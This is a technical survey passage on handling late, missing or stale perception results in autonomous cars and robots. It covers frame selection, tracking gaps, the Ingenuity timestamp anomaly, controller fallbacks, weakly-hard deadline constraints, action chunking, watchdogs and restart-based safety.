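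Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, question whether better perception improves decisions. They ran the same detector on small and large images and compared the resulting braking commands. In one set of 3,376 frames, the larger image changed the braking score in only 273. Across their datasets and driving systems, 34–62% of the changes made the decision worse, for instance when the detector found a bus beside the car's path and the car braked hard for it. The results suggest that a one-point gain in streaming accuracy is weak evidence that a car will brake when it should, though they don't show how much old data matters because the study doesn't model delay.

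### Choosing frames for three networks

Several networks that share a processor can fall behind by different amounts, and the system has to combine their results. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues, who had found images up to 15 frames out of date in this situation, presented a system called PP-DNN that selects "critical" frames and regions. It works as follows:

1. It marks a frame as critical if too much time has passed since the last critical one, or if the traffic situation calls for it.
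2. Otherwise, it shrinks the frame to 25 by 25 grey pixels and compares it with the previous one. A similarity below 0.95 makes the frame critical.
3. If the frames look alike, a small tracker checks them. Losing more than one object also makes the frame critical.
4. In each critical frame, the system picks one or more regions around the tracked objects, whichever needs less computation.
5. A dispatcher sends a frame only to a network that has missed its deadline, if there is one. It sends safety-critical frames to all the networks. For other frames, it skips any network that has fallen too far behind, for example by six frames when the limit is 200 ms.
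6. For frames that a network skips, a predictor moves the earlier results along and publishes them.

In a test at 5 frames a second instead of 30, detection got much worse in two periods, when the car steered sharply and when pedestrians were walking nearby. A fixed skipping rule would therefore lose the most information when the car needs it, which is the case for choosing frames by content.

The main experiment ran three networks on one A10G data-centre GPU, one each for detecting objects, detecting lanes and labelling every pixel. The table shows results for 2,629 frames at 30 frames a second. The last column gives the share of objects found, compared with running the detector offline on every frame.

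| Version | Frames with a combined result | Average delay | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 8.6% | 1,989 ms | 14.7% |
| Dispatcher only | 8.1% | 434 ms | 55.8% |
| Dispatcher and critical regions | 10.0% | 571 ms | 43.7% |
| Dispatcher and predictor | 73.2% | 276 ms | 47.7% |
| Complete system | 62.5% | 349 ms | 42.2% |

The dispatcher, which drops outdated frames, accounts for most of the improvement in delay and all of the improvement in objects found. Adding critical regions made both worse on this dataset. On a second dataset, with 12 frames a second, the regions made little difference to the objects found and slightly lengthened the delay.

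The 62.5% also consists mostly of predictions. The slowest network processed only 322 frames (12%), so most of the combined results include at least one predicted part. The size of the improvement is uncertain too. For the version without selection, the paper gives a 99th-percentile delay of 815 ms and a maximum of 2,072 ms, which can't both be right if the average is 1,989 ms.

### What a missing frame does to tracking

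Many trackers match objects between frames by how much their boxes overlap. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 30 pixels wide and moves 6 pixels sideways per frame. Boxes from consecutive frames share 24 of the 36 pixels of width they cover together, an overlap of 67%. If the system drops two frames, the box moves 18 pixels and the overlap falls to 25%. A tracker that requires 50% overlap would treat her as a new person and discard its estimate of her speed. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) notes that short-term velocity estimates also depend on small movements between frames.

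Dropped frames also cause wrong speed estimates if the tracker uses a fixed frame interval. At 30 frames per second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves 10 cm in two intervals. If the system drops the frame in between, the tracker divides the 10 cm by one interval and gets 3 m/s, a running pace. Li and colleagues avoid this by giving their motion filter the actual time between results. The filter also increases its uncertainty after a longer gap, so it gives less weight to its own prediction and more to the new detection.

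*MotionSync* (2026) makes a similar correction when it matches objects. A car travelling at 10 m/s moves 1 metre in 100 ms and 3 metres in 300 ms, so a tracker that searches within 2 metres of the last position loses the car after the longer gap. *MotionSync* instead measures the distance from the predicted position, so only the prediction error remains. With a steady acceleration a, this error is ½aΔt². At 3 m/s², that is 1.5 cm after 100 ms and 13.5 cm after 300 ms, well within the 2 metres.

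Tests can hide these problems. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) warns that a standard evaluation tool can give higher tracking scores at lower frame rates only because it scores fewer frames. To compare frame rates fairly, the researchers scored every run on the same frames, one per second.

Dropping a frame from one sensor can also leave another sensor's data without a match. Apollo combines camera and LiDAR detections only when a LiDAR sweep comes through, so when it drops a sweep, the matching camera detections go unused even though they have already been computed. The alternative is to match results that are close in time. Liu and colleagues allow a difference of up to 300 ms, during which a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s moves 1.5 metres. The object detector and the map of free space may then show the cyclist in different places.

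### Ingenuity's sixth flight

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made its sixth flight on Mars on 22 May 2021. It was supposed to climb to 10 metres, fly 150 metres southwest at 4 m/s, fly 15 metres south while taking pictures, then fly 50 metres northeast and land. Chief pilot Håvard Grip describes what went wrong in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*.

Ingenuity tracked its motion with an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Errors in these measurements add up over time, so the software corrected its estimates of position, speed and tilt using images that a downward-facing camera took 30 times a second. For each image, it read the timestamp, predicted where rocks, ripples and other ground features should appear at that time, and based the correction on the difference between their predicted and actual positions in the image. The software matched features without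 a neural network, but a neural system that combines images with motion data depends on timestamps in the same way.

About 54 seconds into the flight, near the end of the first leg, a glitch lost a single image. At 30 images a second, this would hardly have mattered by itself, but the glitch also gave every later image an inaccurate timestamp, so the software compared each one with a prediction for the wrong moment. If the timestamps were off by one frame interval, for example, the helicopter would have moved 13 cm between the recorded time and the actual time of each image. The software treated such differences as errors in its own estimates and adjusted them, and the control system, which updated its commands 500 times a second, reacted to each false correction.

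The helicopter sped up, slowed down and tilted back and forth for most of the remaining flight, with rolls and pitches of more than 20 degrees and spikes in power use. It still landed safely, about 5 metres from the target. Grip credits the stability margin, since the engineers had designed the control system to tolerate large errors, including timing errors, without becoming unstable. They had also designed the software to ignore the camera during the final descent, to keep the motion estimates smooth near the ground. Once the software stopped using the images, the helicopter stopped swinging and levelled out.

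NASA's account doesn't explain how the glitch shifted the timestamps. Such a shift can happen when a program keeps images and timestamps in separate queues and loses an image but not its timestamp. Every later image then gets the timestamp of the one before it. To prevent this, the capture time should be in the same message as the image, so that the system drops both together. A receiver can also check for a shift. If images normally arrive 20 ms after capture and then, following a gap in the sequence numbers, every one appears to be 53 ms old, the timestamps are probably off by one frame.

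## Controlling a machine with missing or old perception results

A car's controller has to send commands to the steering, throttle and brakes many times a second, whether or not perception has delivered anything new. When no fresh result arrives, it has three basic choices:

- **Hold:** send the last command again.
- **Zero:** send a command of zero.
- **Predict:** estimate the current situation from the last result and compute a new command from that.

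Suppose a car is driving at 12 m/s round a bend with a radius of 100 m when perception results stop for one second. If the controller commands zero steering, the wheels straighten and the car ends up about 0.72 m outside its path. Holding the last steering command works as long as the bend continues, but if the road straightens just after that command, the car ends up about 0.72 m off on the other side. A controller that follows the last planned path, using current readings of speed and rotation, can steer correctly in both cases because the path includes the end of the bend. Similarly, setting the pedal commands to zero releases the brakes of a car that was stopping, and holding them keeps an accelerating car accelerating.

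In Huang and colleagues' mathematical description, hold repeats a command that ignores the car's current motion, so errors build up uncorrected for the whole delay. The driving model in *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a small control network that recomputes the commands 20 times a second from stored perception features and the car's latest speed and rotation. Each step takes 3.8 ms and doesn't have to wait for perception. This corrects for the car's own motion, but not for how other road users have moved since the features were computed.

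### Predicting where a pedestrian is now

A tracker can move other road users forward too. If it last measured a pedestrian at position p with velocity v, its estimate after a time Δt is

p̂ = p + vΔt

The estimate becomes less certain as the data ages. In a standard constant-velocity model, if the errors in position and velocity are unrelated, the variance in each direction is

σ² = σ_p² + σ_v²Δt² + qΔt³/3

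Here σ_p and σ_v are the standard deviations of the measured position and velocity, and q sets the size of the random velocity changes in the model.

Suppose a pedestrian is walking along the pavement at 1.5 m/s, parallel to the road and 1 m from the car's lane. Just after the last frame, she turns and walks straight towards the lane at the same speed. The tracker keeps predicting no sideways movement. With σ_p = 0.1 m, σ_v = 0.3 m/s and q = 0.5 m²/s³, its uncertainty grows as follows:

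| Data age | Predicted sideways movement | Standard deviation | Actual sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0 m | 0.11 m | 0.15 m |
| 0.5 s | 0 m | 0.23 m | 0.75 m |
| 1 s | 0 m | 0.52 m | 1.50 m |

A planner that allows for two standard deviations would treat the lane as possibly occupied after 0.97 seconds, but the pedestrian enters it after 0.67 seconds. A car at 12 m/s travels 3.6 metres in those 0.3 seconds. The formula describes many small random changes of velocity, but a deliberate turn is one large change. A more cautious planner that assumed she might walk in any direction would react in time, but it would also slow down for many people who stay on the pavement.

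### What to do with the late job

The controller also needs a rule for a computation that is still running at its deadline. *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems* (Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer, 2026) describes three options. Kill ends the late job and starts a new one. Skip lets the late job finish and leaves out the next one. Queue lets the late job finish and then immediately runs the waiting one.

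Suppose a job starts every 100 ms, and each new command takes effect at the next multiple of 100 ms. The job that starts at time zero takes 130 ms. The table shows how old the data behind the new command is at 200 ms, depending on how long another run would take.

| Rule | Another run takes 60 ms | Another run takes 130 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | 100 ms | No new command |
| Skip | 200 ms | 200 ms |
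| Queue | 100 ms | 200 ms |

The Kill strategy, which ends a job that misses its deadline, gives fresh data if the delay was a one-off. Like aborting every late frame, it produces nothing if every run is slow. In *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints*, Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020) also consider it risky to undo a killed job's partial changes to the controller's stored data.

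Kill is also rare in practice. Seidel and colleagues note that common operating systems don't offer it, and that controllers usually finish their computation and check the time only at the end, which amounts to skip. Most methods for designing controllers that tolerate misses still assume kill, because a killed job has the same effect as a lost network message, which control theorists had already studied.

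Maggio and colleagues combined these rules with hold and zero and calculated how many consecutive misses two systems could tolerate. One was an unstable machine, comparable to a Segway, with a new command every 10 ms. The other was an electric steering motor with a new command every 10 microseconds.

| Command after a miss | Late job | Unstable machine | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Kill | 1 | Any number |
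| Zero | Skip | 1 | 17 |
| Zero | Queue | 1 | 1 |
| Hold | Kill | 5 | 2 |
| Hold | Skip | 2 | 1 |
| Hold | Queue | 0 | 0 |

Hold is better for the unstable machine because it falls over without a command, while zero is better for the motor because its currents settle by themselves when the voltage is removed. "Any number" means only that the currents won't grow without limit, since a motor that never receives a voltage doesn't steer. The tolerated misses also cover little time, with five lasting 50 ms on the unstable machine and 17 lasting 0.17 ms on the motor.

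Queue did worst here, although Seidel and colleagues cite a more recent experiment in which it helped. Queue's outcome is hard to predict because the late job, the waiting job, both or neither may finish in a given period.

### Counting the misses

A weakly hard constraint allows some deadline misses but limits their pattern. One common form allows at most m misses in any k consecutive frames. With m = 2 and k = 10, a system running at ten frames a second may miss at most two deadlines in any second. Another allows at most n misses in a row.

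The notation is easy to misread. Maggio and colleagues use m for the number of misses allowed, while Xu and colleagues use it for the number of deadlines the system must meet. A limit of two misses in ten frames is therefore (2, 10) in the first convention and (8, 10) in the second.

Maggio and colleagues argue that a limit on consecutive misses is as relevant to industry as a limit on misses within a window. To save money, many products load their processors to more than 80%, and a brief overload can make them miss a large share of deadlines together. A controller that tolerates any pattern with up to m misses in a row also tolerates up to m misses in any k frames, because a window with at most m misses can't contain more than m in a row. The reverse doesn't hold, because a limit of two in a row would let a system miss two frames out of every three indefinitely, which a limit of two in ten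 forbids. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* therefore calls the consecutive test pessimistic for other patterns and analyses those directly.

### Two misses or five

The test by Maggio and colleagues checks whether errors shrink over every permitted sequence of hits and misses. For a system with a single state, the test needs only multiplication. Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane. In a period without a fresh result, the controller commands zero and the distance grows by a quarter, so the miss factor is 1.25. In a period with a fresh result, the controller subtracts 0.85x, so the hit factor is 1.25 − 0.85 = 0.4. This example ignores the delay between measuring and acting.

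After i misses and one hit, the distance has changed by a factor of

0.4 × 1.25^i

The system is stable with up to n consecutive misses if this factor is below 1 for every i from 0 to n. The last column assumes the car starts 0.5 m from the centre.

| Misses before the hit | Factor over the cycle | Greatest distance in the first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 m |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.78 m |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.98 m |
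| 4 | 0.98 | 1.22 m |
| 5 | 1.22 | 1.53 m |

With two misses before every hit, the car gets 37% closer to the centre in each cycle. With five, it gets 22% further away in each cycle and leaves the road if the pattern continues. After a single run of five misses followed by many hits, the car's deviation from the centre would still die out mathematically.

Real machines have several states, such as position, heading and speed, so each factor becomes a matrix. Two matrices that each shrink errors when repeated can still make errors grow when combined. Maggio and colleagues found systems that were stable when exactly n misses preceded every hit but unstable when the number varied between zero and n. They therefore calculate the joint spectral radius, which is the highest average growth factor that any permitted sequence can produce. The system is stable if and only if this radius is below 1.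 No algorithm can decide this in every case, but software can calculate upper and lower bounds. For the unstable machine with hold and kill, the bounds prove stability with five misses and instability with eight, but are inconclusive for six and seven.

A stable system can still be unsafe. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so in the example it leaves its lane after three misses, even though the system passes the stability test with four. Cervin and Maggio also conclude that stability can't be the only criterion, and they analyse how a system recovers after a burst of misses.

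Xu and colleagues instead calculate how far the machine can stray from the path it would follow without misses, and call it safe if that distance stays below a set threshold. At ten frames a second, ten seconds allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of hits and misses, too many to check individually, so they calculate an upper bound on the distance that covers every permitted pattern. Seidel and colleagues use the limit on misses earlier, when they design the controller. On a Furuta pendulum, which a rotating arm balances upright, their controllers clearly outperformed ones designed without regard to misses.

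### Scheduling perception and control together

A designer can also reduce the harm from delay by changing the order of the computations. In *Perception Computing-Aware Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems*, Hobbs, Roy and colleagues (2021) simulated a system with two commands, one that took 25 ms to compute and one that took 175 ms. They scored each schedule by adding up the system's errors and control effort, so a lower score is better.

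| Schedule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Short computation first, each command applied when ready | 19.83 |
| Long computation first, each command applied when ready | 26.83 |
| Both commands applied at 200 ms | 26.88 |

The wrong order makes control performance 35% worse, even though the processor does the same work in all three cases. The best order depends on how strongly each command affects the machine, so running the shorter job first isn't always best.

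Singh, Molla and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Perception-based Autonomous Systems on CPU-GPU platforms*, divided a fixed time between a YOLOv8 detector with early exits and a controller that plans several steps ahead. A deeper exit improves detection but leaves the controller less time to plan. They ran both on a Jetson Xavier NX, which drove a simulated car at 10 m/s. The deepest exit with the shortest planning horizon kept to the lane poorly. The shallowest exit with the longest horizon did well by day, but at night and in rain the detector missed features such as lane markings. A combination chosen for each scene did best in all three conditions. This is only weak evidence that the method would work on new roads, because it selected each combination by its error on the same scene.

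A robot can also switch perception modes as it moves. In *Latency vs precision*, Aldana-Lopez, Aragues and Sagues (2023) consider modes that range from fast and noisy to slow and precise. The robot holds its command while each mode runs, so each mode changes the expected error through its own matrix, much as deadline hits and misses do. Their scheduler builds short sequences of modes that are guaranteed to bring the expected error towards zero, and chooses among them based on accuracy and processor use.

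Faster hardware doesn't remove the need for scheduling. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) simulated a motor controller that shared an accelerator with a language model. The controller missed 74% of its deadlines when it couldn't interrupt the model, and faster memory alone lowered this only to 72%.

### Robots that act while the next inference runs

Large models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements are often too slow to compute each movement separately, so they output a chunk of future actions, for example 50 actions of 20 ms each. The robot pauses if it waits for the next chunk, and it may jerk if it switches to a new chunk as soon as one is ready. Averaging the old and new chunks could steer the arm into an obstacle if one chunk goes above it and the other below.

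Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solved this with real-time chunking:

1. The system estimates the delay d, in actions, from the longest recent inference.
2. It starts inference on the newest image while the robot continues with the old chunk. The next d actions are frozen, because the robot will have carried them out before the new chunk is ready.
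3. The model generates a new chunk that begins with the frozen actions. It keeps the following actions close to the old chunk, with less and less weight further ahead, and fills in the end freely.
4. The robot switches to the new chunk after the last frozen action.

Black and colleagues tested it for 28 hours on two-armed robots that folded shirts, plugged in cables and lit a candle with a match. The robots completed their tasks just as quickly with 100 or 200 ms of added delay. Robots that paused between chunks got steadily slower as the delay increased, and robots that averaged chunks shook enough to trigger their protective stop.

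The robot can't respond to anything new during the frozen actions. With 200 ms added, d was about 16 actions, or 320 ms. If the system started inference every 25 actions, the robot could take up to 820 ms to react to an event just after one image, because it would carry out up to 25 actions before the next image and 16 more before the new chunk. That delay may not matter when folding a shirt, but a car at 12 m/s would travel almost 10 metres in that time. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes the same trade-off for agents that play computer games, where queuing more actions covers a longer inference but delays the first reaction to new evidence. In *Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?* (2026), a robot model succeeded in 76% of attempts when it carried out 20 actions from each chunk and in 56% when it carried out all 50.

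*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared real-time chunking with newer methods on a simulated robot arm. The table gives approximate success rates.

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Switch chunks with no correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Predict the robot's own future position | 57–61% | 55–56% |
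| Correct every action with a small, fast network | 70% | 58% |

The prediction row is an upper limit because the simulation supplied the true future positions. The small network receives the latest image at every step, so it can respond while the large model is still running.

Real-time chunking did much worse here than on the real robots. This may be partly because Agouzoul carried out all 50 actions of each chunk, while the original method needs part of the old chunk to overlap the new one. Most of the real-robot tasks also let the robot retry after a mistake. A moving car often can't retry, and unlike a robot arm, it can't pause while it computes.

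### Results that arrive on time but are wrong

The main objection to the stability theorems is that any result that arrives on time counts as a hit, whether or not it is correct. Maggio and colleagues assume that the controller can measure the machine's state or reconstruct it. Hobbs and colleagues explicitly exclude perception errors. Aldana-Lopez and colleagues include them, but as random noise that averages to zero.

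Perception errors often don't average out. Suppose the lane detector in the one-state example mistakes a repair seam for the lane marking and places the car 0.7 m from its true position. The controller keeps correcting towards the wrong point, and the car settles 0.99 m from the centre, outside its lane, even though the detector meets every deadline. A detector that overlooks the same pedestrian in ten consecutive frames can also score ten deadline hits. Early exits and smaller images can make this worse, because they turn deadline misses into hits by accepting less accurate results.

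The calculation can also include a bound on the perception error. Xu and colleagues calculate how widely the machine's possible positions spread over time when the estimator can be wrong by up to 20% in each state. In the lane example, a car that starts at the centre and gets every result on time stays in its lane if the measured position is never wrong by more than 0.60 m. If two missed results can precede each one that arrives on time, the limit falls to 0.24 m. Timing and accuracy requirements therefore need to be set together, since a detector that is accurate enough with fresh data may not be accurate enough with occasional misses.

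A bound like this doesn't cover a pedestrian the detector never reports, because there is no measured position whose error it could limit. The theorems are more useful for keeping a car on a path already known to be clear. That task relies largely on speed and rotation sensors, which don't need a neural network. Showing that the path is clear requires separate evidence about how often the detector misses people.

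### A limit on data age

Another reply is to limit how long the car may act on old evidence. The earlier stopping formula can give a speed limit for any delay. If T is the time from the capture of the last usable frame to the start of braking, R the distance that the frame showed to be clear and a the deceleration, the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance is

v_max = a(√(T² + 2R/a) − T)

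For R = 40 m and moderate braking of 3.42 m/s², the limits are:

| Total delay | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 54 km/h |
| 1 s | 48 km/h |
| 2 s | 40 km/h |
| 3 s | 33 km/h |

The car can drive at the lower speed if perception is consistently slow, but it has to stop if results stop arriving, because the data keeps getting older. At 12 m/s, it has the 1.58 seconds calculated earlier, so allowing 0.3 seconds to send the command and build up brake force leaves a data-age limit of 1.28 seconds.

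This limit covers only obstacles that were outside the clear distance in the last frame. The pedestrian on the pavement could enter the lane after 0.67 seconds, so the machine needs a shorter limit or a lower speed when people are near the road.

The age has to be measured from the capture of the original frame. If a predictor gives each estimate a new timestamp, the data will always appear fresh and the limit will never take effect. Rough results from early exits can also keep the data looking fresh, so a designer could track the age of the last full-accuracy result separately and make the car slow down after a long series of early exits. Neither age can be used to detect errors in a full-accuracy result.

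The car also has to steer while it stops. Stopping from 12 m/s under moderate braking takes 3.5 seconds and 21 metres, and keeping the steering angle fixed for that long could take the car off the road in a bend. Each plan therefore needs to include a path to a stop, so the controller already has one when perception fails.

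## Restarting a component that has stalled

Braking to a stop protects the car when perception fails, but it doesn't repair perception. A detector that has crashed, or that is waiting for a GPU job that never finishes, produces nothing more until something restarts it. A watchdog does this automatically. The component signals at regular intervals, and each signal resets a timer. If the timer runs out, the watchdog restarts the component or the whole computer. (The watchdog on Que and colleagues' FPGA only republishes an old map and leaves the computation running.)

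### Hardware and software watchdogs

A hardware watchdog is a separate circuit from the computer it monitors. Applied EE's *Watchdogs & Recovery* explains that it has its own oscillator, so it keeps counting even if the main clock fails. A software watchdog is a program that runs on the computer it monitors. On Linux this is often systemd, which starts and manages the other programs. CentOS's *Watchdogs*, a guide to Linux in cars, warns that systemd relies on ordinary Linux timers and stops working if the core of the operating system crashes. But systemd can restart a single program, whereas a hardware watchdog usually resets a whole processor. A car can use systemd for single programs and a hardware watchdog in case systemd itself stops.

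The simplest type, a timeout watchdog, accepts a signal any time before its limit, so a program stuck in a tight loop that signals every 5 ms would never trigger it. A windowed watchdog also rejects signals that come too early, for example less than 80 ms after the last one. A question-and-answer watchdog requires the correct result of a small calculation with each signal. A multi-stage watchdog takes a mild action at its first timeout and a stronger one at the next.

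### Alive, on time and in order

Carmakers and their suppliers agree on common software standards through a partnership called AUTOSAR. Under AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2023), developers place checkpoints in a program, and the program reports each one it reaches. The watchdog manager can then make three checks:

- Alive supervision counts how often a checkpoint comes up in a given time, with a minimum and a maximum.
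- Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints.
- Logical supervision compares the order of the checkpoints with the order the developers intended.

Suppose a detector handles ten frames a second. The alive check verifies that the detector produces 8 to 12 results a second, the deadline check verifies that each inference takes 20 to 150 ms, and the logical check verifies that a new frame, an inference and a result occur in that order.

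| Fault | Alive | Deadline | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference hangs | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |
| One inference takes 300 ms | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| The camera delivers only five frames a second | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The program skips inference and publishes the last result | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| The detector overlooks a pedestrian | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

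The table assumes well-placed checkpoints. If the only checkpoint is at the start of the program's cycle, the manager can check only that the cycle keeps restarting on schedule, according to AUTOSAR. Until a 2019 release added timeout detection, the deadline check also did not catch a program that never reached the second checkpoint. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Platform Health Management* (2025) applies the same checks on AUTOSAR's platform for more powerful car computers. Its listed limitations include a failure-reporting method that is insufficient when several failures occur together.

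The manager is software too, so a hardware watchdog backs it up. The manager regularly renews a countdown. If it stops, the countdown runs out, then the hardware timer runs out and the processor resets. The watchdog can't catch a faulty manager that keeps renewing the countdown, so AUTOSAR's *SWS WatchdogManager*, an earlier edition of the specification, suggests putting checkpoints inside the manager as well.

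### A heartbeat that continues during a hang

Developers sometimes send the heartbeat from a separate thread. For example, this thread might signal every 50 ms while another thread hands a frame to the GPU and waits for the result. If the GPU job never finishes, the second thread waits forever. The heartbeat continues because it only requires that the program is running and the operating system still schedules it, so the watchdog never acts.

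One remedy is to signal the watchdog only after publishing a result from a new frame. If the heartbeat has to stay in a separate thread, that thread can check the capture time of the latest result and stop signalling when that result is too old.

A watchdog can miss a failure even when the signal is sent from inside the processing loop. In an example from OpenMV, which makes small programmable cameras, the program signals at the start of each frame, processes the frame, and logs any error so that the loop can continue. This avoids a reset after a single bad frame. But if every frame fails with an error, the loop still signals on time and the camera produces nothing. Counting consecutive failures and withholding the signal after, say, five would fix this.

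### Choosing the timeout

A short timeout causes restarts of components that were only slow, and a long one leaves the car without perception for longer. Suppose the gap between a detector's results exceeds 300 ms once in 100,000 frames and 500 ms once in ten million, and the detector recovers by itself each time. At ten frames a second, these are the consequences:

| Timeout | Distance before detection, at 12 m/s | False restarts in one car | In 10,000 cars driving an hour a day |
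|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 3.6 m | One every 2.8 hours | 3,600 a day |
| 500 ms | 6 m | One every 278 hours | 36 a day |

The longer timeout adds 2.4 metres of travel and prevents 99% of the false restarts. A false restart can do more harm than the delay that triggered it, because it turns a pause of a third of a second into an outage of several seconds. An attacker who can slow the network could trigger such restarts.

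Developers often set the timeout by trial and error. Auterion raised a watchdog's limit from 3 to 5 seconds in its drone software because a burst of messages at the start of logging could hold up the logger for more than 3 seconds (*apx4 3.1.1* release notes). In the open-source engine controller *rusEFI*, Belomutskiy and andreika (2023) use a 500 ms limit but define a separate 5-second limit for writes to flash memory (*mpu_watchdog.h*).

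Different faults can also have different time limits. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports that a robot's computer detected a hung neural-network accelerator in 2 ms, a lost heartbeat in 52 ms and a sensor fault in 2.01 seconds. The designers set thresholds of 50 ms for the heartbeat and 2 seconds for the sensor so that brief disturbances would be ignored.

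Another way to avoid false restarts is to tolerate a few failed checks, as AUTOSAR's alive supervision can. If the check in the earlier example runs once a second and tolerates two failures, it reports a hang after 2.2 to 3.2 seconds, depending on when the hang begins relative to the checks. At 12 m/s, that is 26 to 38 metres of travel.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) derives the timeout from the worst-case response time, the longest a task can take to finish after it becomes ready. Each critical task writes its completion time to memory that keeps its contents through a restart. If a task starts every 100 ms and always finishes within 60 ms, a monitor checks 60 ms after each start whether the latest completion time belongs to the current cycle. If it doesn't, the monitor withholds its signal to the watchdog, which then resets the computer. This method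 causes no false restarts and wastes almost no time, but it needs a proven bound on the response time, which is hard to get for a neural network on a GPU.

A multi-stage watchdog makes it easier to choose a timeout. It could make the car brake gently after 300 ms and restart the detector only after one second. A false alarm at the first stage would then slow the car instead of interrupting perception for several seconds, though braking unnecessarily is risky if another car is close behind.

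### How long a restart takes

Recovery begins with detection and ends when the car again has usable tracks of the objects around it. No single experiment measured all the stages on one embedded computer, so this estimate combines figures from several systems:

| Stage | Time | Distance at 12 m/s | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the stall | 0.50 s | 6.0 m | Heartbeat threshold in a racing car |
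| Starting the process | 0.64 s | 7.7 m | Average for one program in a driving stack |
| Setting up the GPU | 0.50 s | 6.0 m | Assumed |
| Loading the weights | 0.20 s | 2.4 m | Minimum for a LiDAR detector on disk |
| First inference | 0.30 s | 3.6 m | Fastest of several large robot models |
| Seven more frames for tracking | 0.70 s | 8.4 m | Eight readings at ten frames a second |
| Total | 2.84 s | 34.1 m | |

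The racing threshold comes from *HALO* (2025). The process start time comes from *Guardauto* (2020), which timed a small localization program that doesn't run a neural network. The LiDAR detector is one of those that Wang and colleagues keep in memory. Gog and colleagues' policy waits for the eight readings before it predicts where road users are heading.

The time for the first inference varies most. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) measured 0.3 to 5.2 seconds from the end of model loading to the end of the first run. With the slowest model, the total would be 7.7 seconds and 93 metres. A small detector would probably be faster than these large robot models, but small networks also start slowly relative to their normal speed. In *Deep Learning for Low-Latency, Quantum-Ready RF Sensing* (2024), a classifier of radio signals took 115 ms for its first batch after a GPU reset and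 6.5 ms for later ones. A detector should therefore run a few test images before it reports that it is ready.

Loading time depends on whether the weights are still in the computer's main memory. In *Understanding Large Language Models in Your Pockets* (2024), one tablet took up to 20 seconds to make a language model's weights accessible from storage, but 1.2 seconds when it had used them recently. Restarting only the detector may leave its weights file in memory, but rebooting the computer clears it. Even with faster storage, the other stages of a restart still take time. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a language model took 11 seconds to restart on a server that already had the weights in memory.

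A car that brakes moderately as soon as the watchdog acts travels 25 metres instead of 34 in the 2.84 seconds and slows from 12 to 4 m/s. It can then release the brakes if the new tracks show a clear road. Betz and colleagues timed a restart of all of Autoware at 3.8 to 23 seconds, during which a car that stayed at 12 m/s would travel 46 to 276 metres.

### When a restart is safe

A restart is safe only if the machine stays out of dangerous states for the entire outage and can still avoid them afterwards. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) state this as a theorem in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*. They restart a computer regularly to remove any attacker who has taken it over, and they calculate how long the computer can run before the next restart.

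A state is admissible if it breaks no safety rule, such as a helicopter not touching the ground. It is recoverable if a simple, trusted safety controller could take over there and keep the machine admissible from then on. S is the set of admissible states, R the set of recoverable ones, δ the time until the restart begins and T_r the time it takes. The restart is safe if:

1. For the whole time δ + T_r, every state the machine could reach under any commands at all lies in S.
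2. From every state it could be in at the end of that time, the safety controller keeps it in S for a further time T_α.
3. After T_α, it is in R.

The same conditions apply to a stalled detector if δ is the watchdog's timeout and "any commands" means whatever the car does without perception. Suppose a car holds its speed during the 2.84-second outage in the table, and a stationary obstacle is 40 metres ahead when the stall begins. At 12 m/s, the car has covered 34 metres when perception returns. The first condition holds because it hasn't hit anything, but it needs 21 metres to stop at 3.42 m/s² and has only 6, so it hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. At 7 m/s it would stop after 27 metres, and the highest speed from which it could stop in time is 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. If the car instead brakes when the watchdog acts, it stops from 12 m/s within 27 metres, however long the restart takes.

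Abdi and colleagues compared a model helicopter on a stand with a simulated warehouse heating system. The helicopter's computer rebooted in 390 ms and could run for at most 1.23 seconds before its next restart, or less if the helicopter was already sinking. The warehouse's computer could run for up to 6,235 seconds, because even a malicious controller needs that long to overheat or chill the room. The main controller was available 99.9% of the time in the warehouse and 64.3% on the helicopter, which is much closer to the case of a car in traffic.

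*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* analyzes whether critical tasks can still finish on time when the system reboots only after a fault. In one example, three tasks share a processor. They need 1, 2 and 4 units of time and run every 3, 8 and 22 units. Without a restart, all three meet their deadlines. A restart just before time 10 makes the longest task lose the 3 units of work it has completed and miss its deadline at time 22, even if the restart takes no time.

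The guarantee also depends on Abdi and colleagues' assumptions that faults can silence the safety controller but not change its commands, that sensor readings stay correct, and that faults are far enough apart for the tasks to catch up. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) extends the approach to machines with nonlinear dynamics, using a controller that needs to send only one command after each restart.

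### Restarting only one part

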